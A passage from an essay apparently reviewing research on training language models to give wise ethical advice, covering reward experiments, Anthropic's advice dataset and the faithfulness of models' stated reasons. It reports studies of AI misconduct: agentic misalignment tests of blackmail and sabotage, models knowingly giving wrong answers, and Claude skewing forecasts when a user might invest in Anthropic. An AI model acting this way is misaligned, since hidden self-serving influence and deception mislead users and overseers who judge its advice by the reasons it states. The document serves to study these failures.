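The table also gives the best result at any point in training, as measured on the test dilemmas themselves, which overstates how well the method works. The deontological model peaked halfway through and then got worse. Still, the utilitarian model's change is too large to be explained by picking the best point. A small model learned from 119 dilemmas to apply a theory to dilemmas it hadn't seen, although these came from the same collection and its earlier training had probably included a good deal about utilitarianism. It is unclear whether rewarding the reasoning helped, because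 An and Du report no run that rewarded the choice alone.

Training for virtue ethics produced no improvement. An and Du think this is because the model already leaned that way, though a score of 0.586 left plenty of room for improvement. Another possible explanation is that virtue ethics has no formula that leads from a situation to a verdict, so a model can learn less from keywords and a right answer. One unsuccessful run can't establish that. If it's true, this kind of reward may also work poorly for practical wisdom, which belongs to the same tradition. That would presumably not surprise Askell and colleagues, who wanted ethical skill more than ethical theory.

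### From good conduct to good advice

Anthropic's tests measure whether a model avoids blackmail, sabotage and framing people. An adviser could avoid all three and still tell Willa something foolish. These cases don't call for much practical wisdom, since a rule against blackmail works well enough. The difficult-advice data deals with harder questions, but the researchers used it for training and didn't measure whether the trained model gave better advice.

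Anthropic published one conversation from the data, chosen at random. A security specialist for a power grid explains that automatic defences need a person's approval to affect more than 10% of the network's capacity. The rule dates from 2019, when an automated response cut off 47,000 customers, but attackers now exploit the wait for approval. He asks whether the limit should be 20% or 25%. Claude asks why the 2019 response went wrong and whether anyone has fixed the cause. It suggests letting easily reversible measures run automatically and says the real problem may be slow approval, but it declines to recommend a number.

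Much of this is what one would hope for from a wise adviser, including the search for the missing fact and the questioning of how the problem was put. But he had asked for a number, and he may have closed the conversation feeling that his question had been returned to him unanswered. The answers had been rewritten to fit a document that strongly emphasizes human oversight. A model trained on thousands of them might learn to return hard decisions to the user, which would be little help to Willa, who already knows that the decision is hers.

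Research at OpenAI best answers the objection that good conduct isn't good advice. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations about subjects such as health, law and business. They rewarded 15 traits, including truthfulness, caution about irreversible harm, and openness about the limits of one's own thinking. Compared with a model given the same amount of ordinary training, theirs did better on 44 of 53 separate tests and scored an average of 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53.

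Some of those tests measure advice. The model improved on health questions that the researchers graded with criteria written by doctors, and a version trained without any conversations about health or science made similar gains. Training in good judgement on some subjects can therefore improve advice on others. This is weaker evidence about training on reasons, because the model was rewarded for showing the traits, not for explaining its choices. Doctors can also agree on much of what a good answer about chest pain should contain, while five counsellors might each want something different in a letter to Willa.

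Claude's good conduct is also less reliable than the near-perfect scores suggest. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) found that newer Claude models still misbehaved in some new scenarios, and sometimes knowingly gave a wrong answer for moral reasons. Kutasov and colleagues had said that their tests covered a finite set of failures and couldn't rule out others. A model that acts on sincere moral reasons can still judge badly, like McDowell's kind person who overlooks somebody else's rights.

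### A model that learns from its own second thoughts

In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the advice and then rewrote it, and the researchers trained the same model on the result. No counsellor or philosopher corrected the answers. The constitution supplied some human guidance, but it doesn't mention unpaid loans between siblings. The judgement in the rewritten answers must have come mostly from the model, and so from the human writing on which Anthropic first trained it.

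The dataset's small size supports this. If the published conversation is of typical length, 3 million tokens amount to only two or three thousand conversations, probably too few to teach a model ethics from scratch. As with Delphi, which also needed few examples, training on them seems to have taught the model which of its existing abilities to use.

This matters if we hope training will make a model wiser than it already is. If Claude tends to assume that family quarrels should end in forgiveness, it will probably do so when rewriting too, and the next model will learn both the assumption and a fluent defence of it.

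But Willa won't paste a constitution into her letter, so judgement that a model uses only when reminded isn't much help to her. People also advise better after reflection, as the Berlin participants did. In letters where it matters why the son stopped paying, a question about his reasons might appear in 60% of a model's first drafts and 90% of its revised ones. Training on the revisions could bring the first drafts close to 90%, which would be a large improvement for the people writing in, whatever its source.

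The remaining 10% would be letters in which the model misses the question even on a second reading, and more rewriting by the model is unlikely to fix them. A developer could have experienced counsellors do the sixth step for a few hundred letters, train one model on their versions and another on Claude's, and see which gives better advice. If the counsellors' letters made no difference, the model probably already had the counsellors' knowledge. If they led to better advice, human demonstrations would still be worth their high price. Someone would have to judge the advice, which is itself difficult.

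### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Johnson and colleagues worry that a good output may hide bad reasoning. The same worry applies to written reasons, which may not be what produced the choice. The reasons in Anthropic's data are explanations addressed to the user, and the researchers had turned off the separate mode in which the model thinks before it answers. Askell and colleagues want Claude's visible reasoning to reflect the reasoning that drives its behaviour, but there is evidence that models fall short of this aim.

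Baines and colleagues' model endorsed its charter but still chose profit. Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of an interview with Owain Evans describes a subtler case from Evans's research. When asked how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst, Claude gave lower estimates if the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not if the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. Nobody would write "because you may invest in the company that made me" as a reason for a forecast, so a reader who saw only the explanation couldn't spot the influence.

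One reply is that Anthropic's result doesn't depend on the reasons being faithful. The explanations in the training data were about other people's dilemmas, and training on them changed what the model did in its own. Something in them affected its choices, even if it wasn't exactly their stated meaning. This is a good defence of the method as a way to improve behaviour, but it is less reassuring to someone who wants to check advice by reading the reasons for it.

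Developers can also reward a model when the principles it reports agree with how it responds, as *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes. This improved agreement even on principles that weren't part of the training. But rewarding agreement can't make the principles good, since an adviser that sided with whichever child Willa preferred, and said so, would also earn the reward.

Experimenters can test a stated reason by changing the facts, much as Evans did. If an adviser recommends small instalments because the son is short of money, a letter saying he has savings should get different advice.
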